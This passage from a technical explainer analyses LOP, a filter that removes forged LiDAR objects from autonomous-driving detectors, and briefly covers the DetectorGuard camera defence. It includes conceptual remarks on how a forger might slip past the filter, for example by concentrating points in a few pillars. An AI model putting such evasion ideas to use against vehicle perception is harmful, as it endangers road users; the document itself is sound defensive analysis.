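2. Collect the points in each pillar. If there are more than 1,024, keep a random 1,024. If there are fewer, fill the remaining places with zeros, so that every example has the same size.
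3. Calculate the IoU between the pillar's square and each annotated box, seen from above, and keep the highest value.
4. Label the pillar 1 if that value is above 0.000001, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold in step 4 is so low that almost any overlap between a box and a pillar counts. A box of 4.0 by 1.8 metres covers 7.2 square metres. If it shares an area of c square metres with a 1-square-metre pillar, the IoU is c / (8.2 − c), which exceeds 0.000001 once the shared area is more than about 8 square millimetres. A typical IoU threshold such as 0.5 would not work, because even a pillar wholly inside the box has an IoU of only 1/7.2, or 0.14.

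This makes some labels misleading. A pillar that contains a metre of road and the tip of a bumper is labelled 1. So is a pillar that contains no points but lies inside a real car's box, since the label depends only on the position of the box. The labels also ignore class, so the classifier learns whether a pillar belongs to an annotated object, but not whether that object is a car or a pedestrian.

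This process is ordinary supervised learning, with LOP's labels derived from boxes that people had already drawn. Xiao and colleagues call it "fully self-supervised" and compare it to training a language model to predict hidden words. That is generous, because the hidden words come from the text itself and need no human annotation. Still, a company that has the detector's training data needs no further annotation to train the classifier.

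### Seven features per point

LOP adds three numbers to each point's coordinates and intensity, which gives

(dx, dy, x, y, z, intensity, depth)

Here dx and dy are the point's horizontal offsets from the centre of its pillar, and depth is its distance from the sensor, √(x² + y² + z²). For example, a point might be 6.3 metres ahead of the sensor, 0.8 metres to the left and 1.0 metre below it, with an intensity of 0.4. Its pillar runs from 6 to 7 metres ahead and from 0 to 1 metre to the left, so the centre is at (6.5, 0.5). The point's seven features are (−0.2, 0.3, 6.3, 0.8, −1.0, 0.4, 6.43).

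The coordinates already determine the depth, so including it adds no new information. But Xiao and colleagues found that an early version without it was much less effective at separating forged objects from real ones. In their conference slides, they describe depth as an explicit feature and density as an implicit one, which the classifier has to infer from the set of points.

With x and y as inputs, the classifier could learn where objects usually stand in the training scans, as well as what they look like. A builder who mounts the sensor at a different height or angle would therefore probably need to retrain the classifier.

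### PointNet and DGCNN

Xiao and colleagues built LOP with two existing point-cloud classifiers. One is PointNet, which Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed to handle points in any order. It passes each point separately through the same small network h, which turns the point's features into a list of K numbers. It then takes the largest value in each position of the list across all points, and a final network g turns these K maxima into a prediction:

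f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(max{h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)})

A maximum doesn't depend on the order of the points or on how often each one is repeated, so PointNet would give the same answer if every point in a pillar appeared ten times. This is a drawback for a filter that relies on density. Qi and colleagues prove that at most K of the points, which they call the critical points, determine the output, so removing any of the others has no effect.

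PointNet can still detect density indirectly, because a pillar with many points usually covers more of the surface and so produces more extreme values. But if a forger places a few points where the critical points of a real part would be, the pillar could pass with far too few points.

The other classifier, DGCNN, links each point to its nearest neighbours and calculates features from the differences between them. Its output therefore depends directly on the spacing of the points, which in principle suits the density premise better. In tests on clean data, however, the choice of classifier made little difference.

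### Balancing the examples

Most pillars contain no part of any object. A region 70 metres long and 80 metres wide has 5,600 pillars, and eight cars touching ten pillars each would account for only 80. A classifier that outputs 0 for every pillar would be right for 98.6% of them but would detect none of the cars.

Xiao and colleagues randomly delete negative examples until there are at most 1.5 for each positive one, which here would leave 120 of the 5,520 negatives. Random deletion preserves the original mix, so most of the remaining negatives are probably road or empty space, which are easy to classify. Hedges, poles and walls are more useful negatives because they look more like vehicles, so someone building a classifier might deliberately keep more of them.

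The second measure is the focal loss, from Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce it. The focal loss is

FL = −α (1 − p)^γ log(p)

- p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For a pillar labelled 0, it is the probability of 0.
- −log(p) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.
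- γ (gamma) controls how strongly the formula reduces the loss on easy examples. LOP uses 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues.
- α (alpha) is a weight. LOP sets it to 1.

With these settings and natural logarithms, the effect is as follows:

| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy loss | Focal loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00105 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.173 | 4 times |
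| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.865 | 1.2 times |

A stretch of road that the classifier already labels correctly with probability 0.9 thus has almost no influence on further training, while a pillar that it gets badly wrong keeps most of its weight.

Lin and colleagues developed the focal loss so that detectors evaluating about 100,000 locations per image could train on all of them. LOP uses the focal loss but also discards examples. Lin and colleagues give α a different value for each class, whereas LOP uses the same value for both, so α does nothing to balance the classes in LOP.

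### Voting on a box

Once trained, LOP checks each of the detector's boxes in three steps. It finds the pillars whose IoU with the box, seen from above, exceeds a threshold β (beta) of 0.001. It gives each of these pillars a score of 0 or 1. Then it deletes the box if

(number of pillars scored 1) / (number of pillars found) ≤ B

The two thresholds are easy to confuse because a capital beta looks like a B, and one text version of the paper prints β for both. β determines which pillars vote, and at 0.001 it excludes only those that overlap a car-sized box by less than about 80 square centimetres. B determines how many votes the box needs, and Xiao and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5 or 0.6. If a builder used 0.001 for B by mistake, a single positive pillar would be enough to keep almost any forged car.

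Suppose the detector reports a car 4.0 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The box runs from 6.3 to 10.3 metres ahead of the sensor, and from 0.9 metres left of centre to 0.9 metres right. It touches five rows and two columns of pillars, ten in all. Even the least covered pillar overlaps the box by 0.27 square metres, an IoU of 0.03, so all ten vote.

| Pillars scored 1 | Share | B = 0.5 | B = 0.6 |
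|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 | Delete | Delete |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | Keep | Delete |

The filter deletes a box even if its share of positive pillars exactly equals B, so this box needs at least six positive pillars to be kept when B is 0.5 and at least seven when B is 0.6.

The number of pillars that vote on a box depends on where the box falls on the grid. The same car would touch only eight pillars if it were 0.3 metres closer. It would touch fifteen if it were half a metre further to the left, and many of those would contain only a narrow strip of the car. A real car can therefore pass in one scan and fail in the next, though it looks almost the same.

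Voting makes the decision more reliable than any single pillar if there are enough pillars. Suppose the classifier recognises each pillar of a real object with probability 0.9 and its errors are independent. The filter then keeps a car with ten pillars with probability 0.998 when B is 0.5 and 0.987 when B is 0.6. It keeps a pedestrian who fits inside one pillar with probability 0.9. If the pedestrian's box straddles two pillars, both must pass at either setting of B, and the probability falls to 0.81. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since rain or an awkward viewing angle affects neighbouring pillars together, so the gain for cars will be smaller in practice.

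### Pillars without points

LiDAR points fall only on the sides of a car that face the sensor. For a car directly ahead, most points lie on the rear, and some pillars near the front may have none. Xiao and colleagues divide by the total number of pillars that overlap the box, but do not say whether this total includes empty ones.

Whether empty pillars count toward the share can determine whether the filter deletes a real car. Suppose that six of the car's ten pillars contain points, and that five of those six pass. If empty pillars count as zeros, the share is 5/10 and the filter deletes the car at B = 0.5. If they do not count, the share is 5/6 and the filter keeps the car. The car behind the van is at greater risk of deletion because only two of its pillars contain points. If both pass, its share is 2/10 when empty pillars count and 2/2 when they do not.

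Ignoring empty pillars makes forgery easier. A forger could put all 200 points into two pillars, which is enough to give each the density of a real part, and the classifier would then have to misjudge only those two. Counting empty pillars as zeros would prevent this, but it would also delete many partly hidden cars.

Passing empty pillars through the classifier does not resolve how to treat them, because they consist entirely of zeros and so all receive the same score. That score depends on whether positive or negative examples were more common among the empty pillars in training. To save time, Xiao and colleagues score only pillars that contain points in their version for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, but this approach still needs a rule for which pillars to count in the denominator.

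One compromise is to leave out an empty pillar only if another object or a nearer part of the same car blocks the sensor's view of it. An empty pillar in plain view would still count against the box. This requires some of the beam tracing that makes CARLO slow, but only for a few pillars per box. The builder also has to decide how to handle a box that contains no points, since its share would be 0/0.

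### Points, pillars or whole boxes

A pillar is a compromise between a single point and a whole object. A single point has no shape or density, so a filter that scores points needs additional context. ADoPT, the motion check by Cho and colleagues, gets that context from earlier scans.

At the other extreme, *False Positive Removal for 3D Vehicle Detection with Penetrated Point Classifier* (Woo, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter designed to remove a detector's ordinary errors. The filter places a computer model of a typical saloon car inside each reported box and deletes the box if it finds even one point in the space behind the model. The model is only 82% of the size of the box, so that a slightly misplaced box is not wrongly deleted.

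On KITTI, this removed about 20% of PointRCNN's false boxes and kept 99.9% of the correct ones. Woo and colleagues did not test it against attacks, where the single-point rule would be risky. As with Shadow-Catcher, an attacker could get a real car deleted by injecting points behind it, but here one point would be enough. LOP's vote limits this damage, since changing one pillar out of ten rarely changes the result.

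A trained classifier could also score all the points in a box together. Its score could then reflect how the parts fit together, but each car would supply only one training example instead of about ten. The classifier would also largely repeat the detector's task, so an attack that fools the detector would be more likely to fool the filter too. A weakness of LOP is that it counts votes without checking how the parts fit together, so ten convincing pieces of bodywork pass even if they could not form a real car. DetectorGuard, a camera defence, also scores objectness locally, but it works on images and uses the scores to find hidden objects.

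### Hard votes or averaged scores

The classifier produces a probability for each pillar, and LOP rounds it to 0 or 1 before counting. Averaging the probabilities would retain more information, and the two methods can disagree. For example, if four of ten pillars have a probability of 0.95 and six have 0.45, rounding gives 4/10, and the filter deletes the box at B = 0.5. The average is 0.65, which would keep the box.

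When a few pillars score very confidently as real and most do not, the object may be a real car with one clearly visible side and a sparse far side, which averaging would save. It may also be a forgery whose maker has perfected a few parts and neglected the rest. Hard votes prevent the few confident scores from outweighing the others, so the forger has to make most of the car convincing. This is a good reason to prefer hard votes in a defence, even though averaging might delete fewer real cars in ordinary traffic.

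### Training on real objects only, or on forgeries too

LOP is trained with parts of real objects as positive examples and ordinary background as negative examples. The training data contains no forged cars, so LOP does not depend on examples of any particular attack. However, a forged part belongs to neither group, and the filter works only if the classifier rates it as more like the background. Xiao and colleagues argue that learning what real objects look like also explains why LOP slightly improves precision on clean data, whereas filters designed to recognise forgeries usually reduce it.

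The dataset *Ghost-FWL* (2026) supports the other approach, in which a network learns from labelled false points. Its false points are ghosts, natural reflections that can make a person appear to stand behind a glass wall. Labelled examples suit this problem because glass will keep producing the same kinds of ghost, whereas an attacker can study the examples and produce different false points.

A builder could still add known forgeries to LOP's negative examples, but should choose them carefully. One of the three attacks in the pilot study takes the real points of partly hidden cars and moves them closer to the victim. If the builder labels the forged pillars 0, while similar pillars from real, partly hidden cars nearby are labelled 1, the classifier may learn to reject the real cars.

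Real objects can also cause trouble when they appear in artificial scenes. Developers of LiDAR detectors often copy cars from one scan and paste them into another, so that the detector has more objects to learn from. The pasted cars may lack realistic occlusion; for example, a car behind a wall may appear in full. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this practice teaches detectors to accept injected cars. Of their nine detectors, CenterPoint was the least accurate on clean data. In their hardest test with a stationary phantom, CenterPoint reported the phantom in 32% of cases, while MSF-8f, which was much more accurate on clean data, reported it in 54%.

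Their evidence for the cause is indirect. To separate the possible explanations, they gave one detector a memory of which space was occupied, and it became slightly more vulnerable to most of the injection attacks. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test the cause more directly. In the meantime, a builder who reuses a detector's training software for LOP should turn pasting off and cut the pillars from unmodified scans.

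## Setting the threshold and measuring the cost

An output filter can fail by keeping a forged object or by deleting a real one. A stricter threshold tends to delete more forged objects but also more real ones. LOP keeps a box only if its share of positive pillars exceeds the threshold, B. Xiao and colleagues directly measured how often LOP fails to remove forged objects, but they measured its deletion of real objects only indirectly. This gap matters because nearly all the scenes a deployed filter processes have not been attacked.

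### Forged cars on KITTI

Xiao and colleagues trained PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN on KITTI, then attacked scenes from its validation set with the three attacks from their pilot study: random points, a printed object and copied cars. They ran only the digital part of the printed-object attack, and only against PointRCNN. Only the copied-car attack needs no access to the detector.

The paper compares LOP with SRS and SOR, which delete points, and with CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, which delete boxes. According to its abstract, LOP removed at least 70% of forged cars in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30%.

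The second figure needs a qualification, because SOR sometimes stopped more forgeries than LOP, by less than 5 percentage points. SOR did best with PointPillars. This probably doesn't contradict the figure, since the paper's introduction limits the comparison to defences with a similar effect on the detector's accuracy. Under attack, SOR always left the detector with lower AP and precision than LOP did.

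The charts also plot 1 − ASR, which is not the share of forgeries that a filter removed. An attack that would have failed anyway counts in the filter's favour. The share removed is

1 − (ASR with the filter / ASR without it)

If the ASR falls from 50% to 15%, the filter has removed 70% of the forged cars, although 1 − ASR is 85%.

The table gives results for PointRCNN, with LOP using PointNet at B = 0.5. The first three columns show AP on cars under each attack.

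| Defence | Copied car | Random points | Printed object | Clean AP | Clean precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.92% | 65.95% | 61.59% | 75.13% | 75.04% |
| SRS | 69.42% | 65.44% | 62.48% | 75.52% | 74.75% |
| SOR (k = 2) | 72.56% | 65.41% | 60.84% | 74.46% | 74.49% |
| CARLO (penetration ratio, 0.7) | 69.22% | 65.97% | 61.41% | 74.63% | 74.35% |
| LOP | 73.32% | 71.87% | 70.82% | 76.49% | 79.29% |

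SOR nearly matched LOP against copied cars but did nothing useful against the other two attacks. LOP helped against all three. With PointPillars, LOP's gains were much smaller, from 70.06% to 70.92% against copied cars and from 68.57% to 69.50% against random points.

Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. SRS should delete about half of the points in a scan, but Xiao and colleagues list its setting as M = 500, and it changed the clean AP of PointPillars by only 0.01 points. Their version may therefore have removed only about 500 of roughly 100,000 points in a scan, which would leave almost all of a forged car's points in place.

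Shadow-Catcher appears only in the PointPillars tests, where its results vary widely with the threshold. At 0.2, the value its designers chose, clean AP fell from 72.34% to 50.58%. At 0.6, AP rose to 79.47%, above LOP's 72.86%, while precision fell from 78.99% to 76.91%. Most cars in a KITTI scan are beyond Shadow-Catcher's range of about 10 metres, which may explain the drop in AP at 0.2.

### A fusion model and mislabelled pedestrians

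Xiao and colleagues also tested LOP with EPNet, a detector that combines LiDAR with camera images. Without LOP, the copied-car attack succeeded in 44.39% of attempts, so adding a camera had not solved the problem. LOP with PointNet reduced the success rate to 0.53% at B = 0.4 and to zero at B = 0.5. At B = 0.5, it also raised clean precision from 46.45% to 64.19%, though EPNet's low initial precision meant there were many false boxes to remove. This is a preliminary result from one fusion model and one attack.

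In the mislabelling test with altered pedestrians, the PointNet version of LOP at B = 0.5 reduced the ASR from 12.86% to 6.44% with PV-RCNN and from 13.39% to 5.50% with PointRCNN. With PointPillars, the ASR fell less, from 4.42% to 3.67%.

### How precision rises while real cars disappear

On clean data, LOP raised precision on cars by 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the detector and settings. But precision alone cannot show that LOP recognises real objects well.

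Let P be the precision before filtering, and s the share of the deleted boxes that were correct. If a filter deletes d boxes out of n, precision afterwards is

(P × n − s × d) / (n − d)

Filtering raises precision whenever the share of deleted boxes that belong to real cars (s) is less than the precision before filtering (P). PointRCNN has a clean precision of 75.04%, so its precision would still rise slightly if 70% of the deleted boxes belonged to real cars.

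The next table compares two invented filters. The scenes contain 840 real cars, and the detector reports 1,000 boxes, of which 750 are correct.

| | False boxes deleted | Real cars deleted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 75.0% | 89.3% |
| Filter A | 54 | 0 | 79.3% | 89.3% |
| Filter B | 70 | 60 | 79.3% | 82.1% |

Both filters match the precision that LOP achieved with PointRCNN, but filter B has lost 60 real cars. The loss may not show up in AP either. The eleven-point version measures precision at recall levels of 0.8 and 0.9 but not in between, and with either filter the detector's recall reaches 0.8 but not 0.9.

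AP gives some protection against a very bad filter. If recall had dropped below 0.8, AP would have lost the whole contribution of the 0.8 recall level, about 7 points here. LOP's AP gains therefore make very large losses of real cars unlikely, but moderate losses are still possible.

The published figures show that LOP deletes some real cars. With PointPillars and DGCNN, raising B from 0.5 to 0.6 increased precision from 83.04% to 83.90% but reduced AP from 73.63% to 72.73%. Deleting a false box cannot lower AP, so the additional deletions must have included correct boxes.

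Some false positives matter too. A box that overlaps a real car with an IoU of 0.4 counts as a false positive at the 0.5 threshold. Deleting it improves precision but may remove the planner's only warning that something was there.

AP can also hide successful attacks. In the ATLAS benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that MSF-8f's mean AP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 in the test where the detector reported 54% of the phantoms. One phantom car among many real ones barely changes the average, so a buyer needs both AP and ASR.

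### Choosing B for each class

Xiao and colleagues varied B from 0.2 to 0.6 with PointRCNN on clean data. These are the results for the PointNet version:

| B | Car AP | Car precision | Pedestrian precision | Cyclist precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No LOP | 75.13% | 75.04% | 47.08% | 56.87% |
| 0.2 | 75.96% | 76.49% | 50.70% | 58.66% |
| 0.3 | 76.21% | 77.15% | 50.94% | 58.93% |
| 0.4 | 76.50% | 78.05% | 50.49% | 61.59% |
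| 0.5 | 76.49% | 79.29% | 49.63% | 61.92% |
| 0.6 | 76.37% | 80.03% | 49.43% | 63.87% |

For cars, a higher B raises precision and barely lowers AP, so 0.5 or 0.6 looks reasonable. For pedestrians, precision peaks at a B of 0.3 and then falls. By the formula above, precision can fall only if the share of correct boxes among those deleted exceeds the precision before deletion. More than half of the extra pedestrian boxes that LOP deleted when B went from 0.3 to 0.6 were therefore correct detections.

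The likely cause is the small number of pillars per pedestrian. A pedestrian's box usually touches one, two or four pillars, so the share of positive ones is almost always 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. LOP deletes a box whose share equals B, so a pedestrian box with one positive pillar out of two is kept at B = 0.4 but deleted at B = 0.5. Pedestrian precision falls most between these two settings for both PointNet and DGCNN. Hardly anything changes between 0.5 and 0.6, since few pedestrian boxes can have a share in that range.

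A builder should therefore give each class its own B. About 0.6 for cars and 0.3 for pedestrians would fit these figures, although the lower setting would also let more forged pedestrians through, an effect the tests did not measure because they forged only cars. It would be safer still to start by limiting how many nearby real objects of each class the filter may delete, based on what the car can tolerate. The builder then finds the highest B that stays within the limit on one set of scans and measures the ASR on another.

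Any such test should include the simpler alternative of raising the detector's own confidence threshold instead of installing a filter. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this would not be enough, because at least a fifth of the phantom detections had a confidence above 0.7 across most of their detectors and injection settings.

### Recall by distance and class

Xiao and colleagues do not include recall among their three metrics, and for pedestrians and cyclists they give precision but not AP. A buyer should ask for recall on the same clean scans with and without the filter. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach, counting each detector's average false positives and false negatives on clean data before it measures any attack.

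A single recall figure would still be too coarse, because results for thousands of distant parked cars could outweigh those for a few pedestrians at a crossing. The buyer should see separate figures for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, in distance bands such as 0 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 40 and over 40 metres. In the two nearest bands, the buyer should also see a separate figure for partly hidden objects, because they most resemble forgeries. For each object the filter deleted, the buyer should know how many scans in a row it was deleted from.

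Xiao and colleagues disclose little about distance, and only in their conference slides. One slide states that 12.95% of false positives were less than 10 metres away and 16.53% less than 20 metres. "False positive" seems to mean a real object that LOP took for a forgery. On that reading, most mistakes involved distant objects, as they argue, but about one in eight were within 10 metres, where a forged car is dangerous. The first 10 metres also had more than three times as many mistakes as the next 10. These figures are shares of the mistakes, not error rates, so they cannot show how often LOP deletes a nearby car.

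The number of objects tested also matters. If a filter deletes none of n independent real objects, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. To show that it deletes fewer than one nearby pedestrian in a thousand, a seller would need to test it on about 3,000 nearby pedestrians with no deletions, counting thirty scans of the same pedestrian as roughly one.

### Whether the tracker repairs wrong deletions

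Xiao and colleagues rely on the tracking software to compensate for LOP's wrongful deletions, because the tracker keeps an existing track for 60 frames without a match. They also calculate that the chance of LOP missing a distant object in several consecutive frames is below 0.1%. Both the 60-frame allowance and the 0.1% estimate are weak points in this argument.

The 60-frame figure comes from camera tracking. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, trace it to a recommendation that a tracker wait 0.2 seconds before confirming an object and 2 seconds before dropping it. They add that real deployments usually use smaller values. LiDAR trackers tend to drop objects much sooner. AB3DMOT (*3D Multi-Object Tracking*, 2019), which Xiao and colleagues cite, drops a track after 2 missed frames.

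| Setting | Frame interval | Frames to confirm | Missed frames before dropping | Time covered | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule cited for LOP | 0.033 s | 6 | 60 | 2 s | 28 m |
| Smaller setting tested by Jia and colleagues | 0.033 s | 2 | 5 | 0.17 s | 2.3 m |
| AB3DMOT on KITTI | 0.1 s | 3 | 2 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |

AB3DMOT's limit on missed frames is typical. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual limit for 3D trackers at fewer than 5 frames, and the student-built self-driving system in *aUToTrack* (2019) uses 5. Counting missed frames is the most common rule for ending a track, according to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024). Engineers can't simply raise the limit, because a long one also preserves ghost tracks, according to *RobMOT* (2024). A forged car that got past the filter for long enough to start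 a track would then remain in the planner's input for up to 2 seconds after the attack stopped.

A tracker may also keep an object in memory without reporting it. Wang and colleagues' tracker never ends a track, but outputs only the tracks that match a detection in the current frame. This keeps identities consistent when cars reappear, but it would not help a planner that must account for a car the filter has just deleted.

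The 0.1% figure seems to assume that errors in consecutive frames are independent. If LOP misses an object in 10% of frames, it would then miss the object three frames in a row with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But consecutive frames show the object from nearly the same angle, behind the same obstruction. If LOP misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van, it is likely to miss the pedestrian again a tenth of a second later.

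LOP can have a low average error rate and still delete some real objects in almost every frame. Suppose it deletes most real objects in 1% of frames each, but deletes each awkward one in 95% of frames. If 1% of real objects are awkward, its average error rate is 1.9%.

- If errors were independent at that rate, LOP would delete a given object in three particular consecutive frames with probability 0.0007%.
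- With the awkward objects, the probability is 0.01 × 0.95³, or 0.86%, more than a thousand times higher.

Even the limit of 60 frames would not protect all the awkward objects, because LOP would delete about 5% of them for 60 frames in a row.

Data from ordinary traffic provide some evidence that vehicles often go undetected for longer than a tracker waits. In Waymo's validation data, Wang and colleagues counted 2,891 cases in which the CenterPoint tracker gave a vehicle a new identity, and in 2,890 of them the tracker had dropped the old track too early. Many of those vehicles were hidden or out of view, so the count doesn't measure detector errors alone.

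Xiao and colleagues also argue that it is much easier to make a tracker create a fake object than forget a real one. This is true if the attacker only suppresses detections, which would have to work for 60 frames under the longer rule. But Jia and colleagues' attack on camera systems needs only two or three frames on average. It shifts the box of a real car slightly to one side, which gives the car's track a false velocity. The track then drifts away, and the real car goes untracked until the software confirms it again.

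The tracker is thus a reasonable way to handle brief, scattered deletions of objects it is already tracking. A seller who relies on it should test the filter and the actual tracker together on continuous recordings, and count the real objects missing from the tracker's output.

### When attacks are rare

Most cars will never encounter a laser attack, so nearly all the detections a filter deletes will come from ordinary traffic. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe LOP.

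A fleet records a million scans, about 28 hours of driving at ten scans per second. An attacker interferes with one scan in 10,000, and the detector reports a forged car in half of those 100 scans. An average scan also yields eight correct boxes and two false ones unrelated to the attack.

| Type of box | Reported | Share deleted | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged by an attacker | 50 | 80% | 40 |
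| Detector's own errors | 2,000,000 | 20% | 400,000 |
| Real objects | 8,000,000 | 1% | 80,000 |

This filter does well on the usual measures. It removes 80% of forged cars, keeps 99% of real objects, and raises precision from 80% to 83%. But for each forged car it removes, it makes about 12,000 deletions, including 2,000 deletions of real objects. Over 99.9% of all deletions happen in scans that nobody has attacked.

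The attacker would have to interfere with one scan in five before the filter deleted as many forged cars as real objects. Even if the error rate on real objects fell from 1% to 0.01%, the filter would still delete 20 real objects for every forged car it removed.

The counts don't measure harm. A forged car 6 metres ahead can cause a collision, while losing a parked car 60 metres away for one scan usually has no effect. The filter also removes 400,000 ordinary false boxes, some of which would have made the car brake unnecessarily. For most owners, this clean-up would be the main benefit and wrongful deletions the main drawback. A fair assessment would therefore compare the number of unnecessary stops the filter prevented with the number of times it hid a real obstacle long enough to delay braking.

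### Running time

In the KITTI experiments, LOP was far too slow for a car. A LiDAR that scans ten times per second leaves 0.1 seconds to process each scan. Processing took 0.060 seconds without a defence, 1.341 seconds with the PointNet version of LOP, and 1.589 with the DGCNN version. CARLO took 0.503 seconds with the penetration ratio and 2.463 with the free-space ratio, while Shadow-Catcher took 0.089. LOP also raised GPU memory use from 1,477 megabytes to 2,283 with PointNet and 3,747 with DGCNN.

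Most of that time was wasted because the code scored every pillar in the scan. For Apollo, Xiao and colleagues scored only the pillars that contained points and overlapped a reported box, and processed them in batches. LOP then added 9.12 milliseconds, raising the total from 33.36 to 42.48 milliseconds and lowering the rate from 29.97 to 23.54 frames per second. That is fast enough for a LiDAR that produces 10 scans per second.

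However, the accuracy figures come from the slow version and the speed figures from the fast one. If skipping empty pillars changes which pillars count in the vote, the two versions will delete different boxes, so a buyer should ask for accuracy and speed figures from the same code. The average time isn't enough either, because the work grows with the number of boxes and will take longest at a crowded junction, where mistakes are most dangerous. The builder must decide in advance what happens when the filter runs out of time. Passing the unchecked boxes to the planner is usually safer than discarding them, because some will be real obstacles.

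### What fifteen simulated drives can show

Xiao and colleagues installed the fast version in Apollo 6.0.0 and drove it through two simulated road scenes with random traffic. LOP reduced the copied-car attack's success rate from 53.66% to 0% and raised precision from 8.33% to 100%. A precision of 8.33% would result from one correct box in twelve, so the attacked scenes may have contained few real objects for LOP to delete by mistake.

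They then tested whether forged cars changed the driving. They took five forged point clouds that had each fooled a detector for at least one frame, and inserted them into 15 test drives. They defined harsh braking as the planner stopping the car in less than a second with no real obstacle ahead. This happened in 2 of the 15 drives without LOP and in none with it.

The result favors LOP but is very weak evidence. If LOP had no effect and the two harsh stops fell at random among the 30 drives, both would land in the undefended group 24% of the time. Zero harsh stops in 15 drives with LOP is also compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, above the 13% observed without it. The drives shared five forged clouds, so they were not 15 independent tests. To show reliably that a filter halves a 13% rate of harsh stops, an evaluator would need about 300 drives with the filter and 300 without.

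Thirteen of the 15 undefended drives had no harsh braking, even though every forged cloud had already fooled a detector, so a high ASR does not translate directly into dangerous driving. The same simulator could measure the opposite error, where the filter rejects a real object. An evaluator could simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, run the scene several hundred times with and without the filter, and compare how far from the pedestrian the car stops.

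## Raising an alert when an object has been hidden

An output filter such as LOP cannot recover a hidden object, but an objectness classifier can still reveal one if it runs alongside the detector as an alert module and searches the whole image.

The detector's own confidence scores are a poor way to detect hidden objects because, as *TRIM* (2026) points out, a missed object may leave no candidate box at all. The evidence has to come from a separate model, and an attacker who knows about that model will try to fool it too. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) therefore built a camera defence around a classifier with a proven limit on the damage an adversarial patch can do.

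### The three parts of DetectorGuard

The base detector is any ordinary detector, with its weights unchanged. Xiang and Mittal used YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN.

The objectness predictor makes a map of where objects probably are:

1. A network called BagNet-33 turns the image into a grid of features, 48 by 48 for an image of 416 by 416 pixels. Each feature depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels, its receptive field. It gives a score for every class, such as dog or car, and for "background".
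2. The predictor replaces every negative score with zero.
3. It slides a window of 8 by 8 cells across the grid, combines the scores inside the window, and adds the result to every cell the window covers.
4. In each cell, it takes the highest total for any class except background. It marks the cell 1 if that total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The finished map has no class labels, so a classifier that confuses bicycles with motorbikes still marks the right place.

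The objectness explainer then clears every marked cell in the map that lies inside one of the base detector's boxes. It runs DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that ADoPT also uses, on the marked cells that remain. A few scattered cells count as noise, but a dense cluster triggers an alert. By default, a cluster needs at least one cell with 24 marked cells within a distance of three.

Suppose a street scene contains a car and a pedestrian, and a patch hides the pedestrian from the base detector. DetectorGuard clears the marks on the car because the base detector has drawn a box around it. The marks on the pedestrian remain and form a cluster, so DetectorGuard outputs an alert.

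### Why a patch can corrupt only a few features

A patch can change a feature only if it overlaps that feature's receptive field. Let the patch be p pixels wide and the receptive field r pixels wide. Along one axis, there are p + r − 1 positions at which the two overlap by at least one pixel. The network has a feature only at every s-th position, where s is the stride, so the number of features the patch can corrupt along that axis is at most

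⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Xiang and Mittal's patch is 32 pixels wide, and BagNet-33 has a receptive field of 33 pixels and a stride of 8. The patch can therefore affect at most ⌈(32 + 33 − 1)/8⌉ = 8 features along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up, or 64 of the 2,304 in the grid. Doubling the patch's width raises the limit to 12 along each axis, or 144 in all. ResNet-50, the network from which BagNet derives, has a receptive field of 483 pixels, which is wider than the whole image, so a patch in the middle could affect every feature.

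The predictor sets negative scores to zero so that even one corrupted feature can't outweigh all the others. Suppose ten features on a dog each contribute 5 to the "dog" score, and a patch corrupts four of them. Without clipping, the attacker might drive each of the four to −100, for a total of −370. With clipping, none of the four can fall below zero, so the total is at least 30. Raising the "background" score doesn't help the attacker either, because the map ignores that class.

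### What the theorem guarantees

Xiang and Mittal certify objects one at a time, on test images with known true boxes. DetectorGuard must first detect the object correctly in the clean image. Then, for every position the patch could occupy, the test zeroes the scores the patch could corrupt and recalculates the map. The object is certified if a dense cluster remains inside its box for every patch position.

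The theorem guarantees that DetectorGuard will either report a box that covers part of a certified object or raise an alert. This holds for anything the attacker prints on the patch and for every position tested. The real map must have at least as many marks on the object as the worst-case map, because the attacker cannot push a score below zero. If no box touches those marks, the cluster remains and triggers the alert.

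The guarantee also holds against adaptive attackers, because the test assumes the lowest possible value for every corrupted feature instead of simulating a particular attack. Knowing the defence can't help an attacker lower those values further.

The guarantee covers only a single patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of a 416 by 416 image. It does not cover faint noise spread over the whole image. A car can't run the test while driving, because the test needs the true bounding boxes.

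"Covers part of the object" is also a weak requirement. A box of the wrong class that overlaps one corner would satisfy it. Because the explainer clears everything inside a box, an attacker who made the base detector report one huge false box could clear the whole map without violating the theorem. Xiang and Mittal argue that partly detecting a pedestrian is enough for a car to make the right decision. That is reasonable for a small box on the pedestrian's legs, but a huge false box gives the planner little information about where the pedestrian is.

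### Certified recall and false alerts

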